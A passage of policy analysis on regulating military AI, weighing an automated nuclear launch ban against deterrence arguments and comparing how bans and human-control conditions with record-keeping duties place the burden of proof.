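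Many people who accept conditions for other military AI reject them for nuclear launch, because one mistake could kill millions. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and correctly reported a false alarm. An automatic system that relied on the same sensors might have launched. If the harm from a mistaken launch were a million times the benefit of a faster one, permission would require a reliability above 99.9999% under the formula for comparing it with a ban, and nobody could test a launch system in enough real crises to establish that.

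The best argument on the other side is deterrence. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. An enemy who knew that killing the president would not prevent a counterattack would have less reason to try. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for a similar purpose. However, submarines already provide much of this guarantee. They are hard to find, and their crews can retaliate after the first strike has landed, so nobody has to trust a warning that may be false.

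Foreign inspectors could hardly verify the American rule, since no country would let them examine its nuclear command system. But verification matters less here than it would for drones, because the United States would benefit from the rule even if Russia had no equivalent. An accidental American launch would be a disaster for Americans whatever software Russia used. Verification matters most when complying alone is dangerous, as it is for a country that gives up autonomous drones while its enemy keeps them.

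The bar also would not stop AI from analysing the warning data that a president sees, and a president with ten minutes to decide may accept the AI's conclusion. A person would still make the decision, as the law requires, but with the same risk of automation bias as an officer who approves targets from a list.

### Who has to prove what

Bans and conditions often place the burden of proof on different people:

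| Rule | What an accuser must show | What the accused must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a visible object | The object exists and belongs to the accused | An innocent explanation |
| Ban on autonomous attacks, with no duty to keep records | Software chose the target | Nothing |
| Condition of human control, with no duty to keep records | No person ordered the attack | Nothing |
| Condition of human control, with a duty to keep records | The accused carried out the attack | A valid record of a human order |

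A ban makes a violation much easier to prove if it covers a visible object, but not if it covers autonomy, because the accuser still has to reconstruct what happened inside a machine that may have destroyed itself. A condition that requires the army to keep records helps the accuser more than a ban on autonomy does, because a missing record counts against the army. Critics who want a ban because they think conditions are too lenient should therefore compare it with this stricter kind of condition.

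Another advantage of a ban is that a government that wants an exception has to persuade the others before it builds the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann, for example, would allow autonomous defences against incoming missiles and shells, but only to protect places or vehicles with people in them, when human reactions are too slow, and under human supervision. Under a general permission with conditions, the government can build the weapon without persuading anyone, and critics have to show that it breaks the rules.

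Placing the burden of proof on the army risks condemning an honest one. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks, all under human control, and loses 2% of the records to enemy fire and faulty equipment. If inspectors count every missing record as a breach, they will wrongly find 200 breaches. But if they tolerate losses of up to 2%, an army that loses no other records could hide 200 autonomous attacks. Inspectors could reduce this problem by examining which records are missing. Enemy fire would probably destroy records from many units and many kinds of attack, so inspectors should be suspicious if most of the gaps come from one unit or from attacks that killed civilians.
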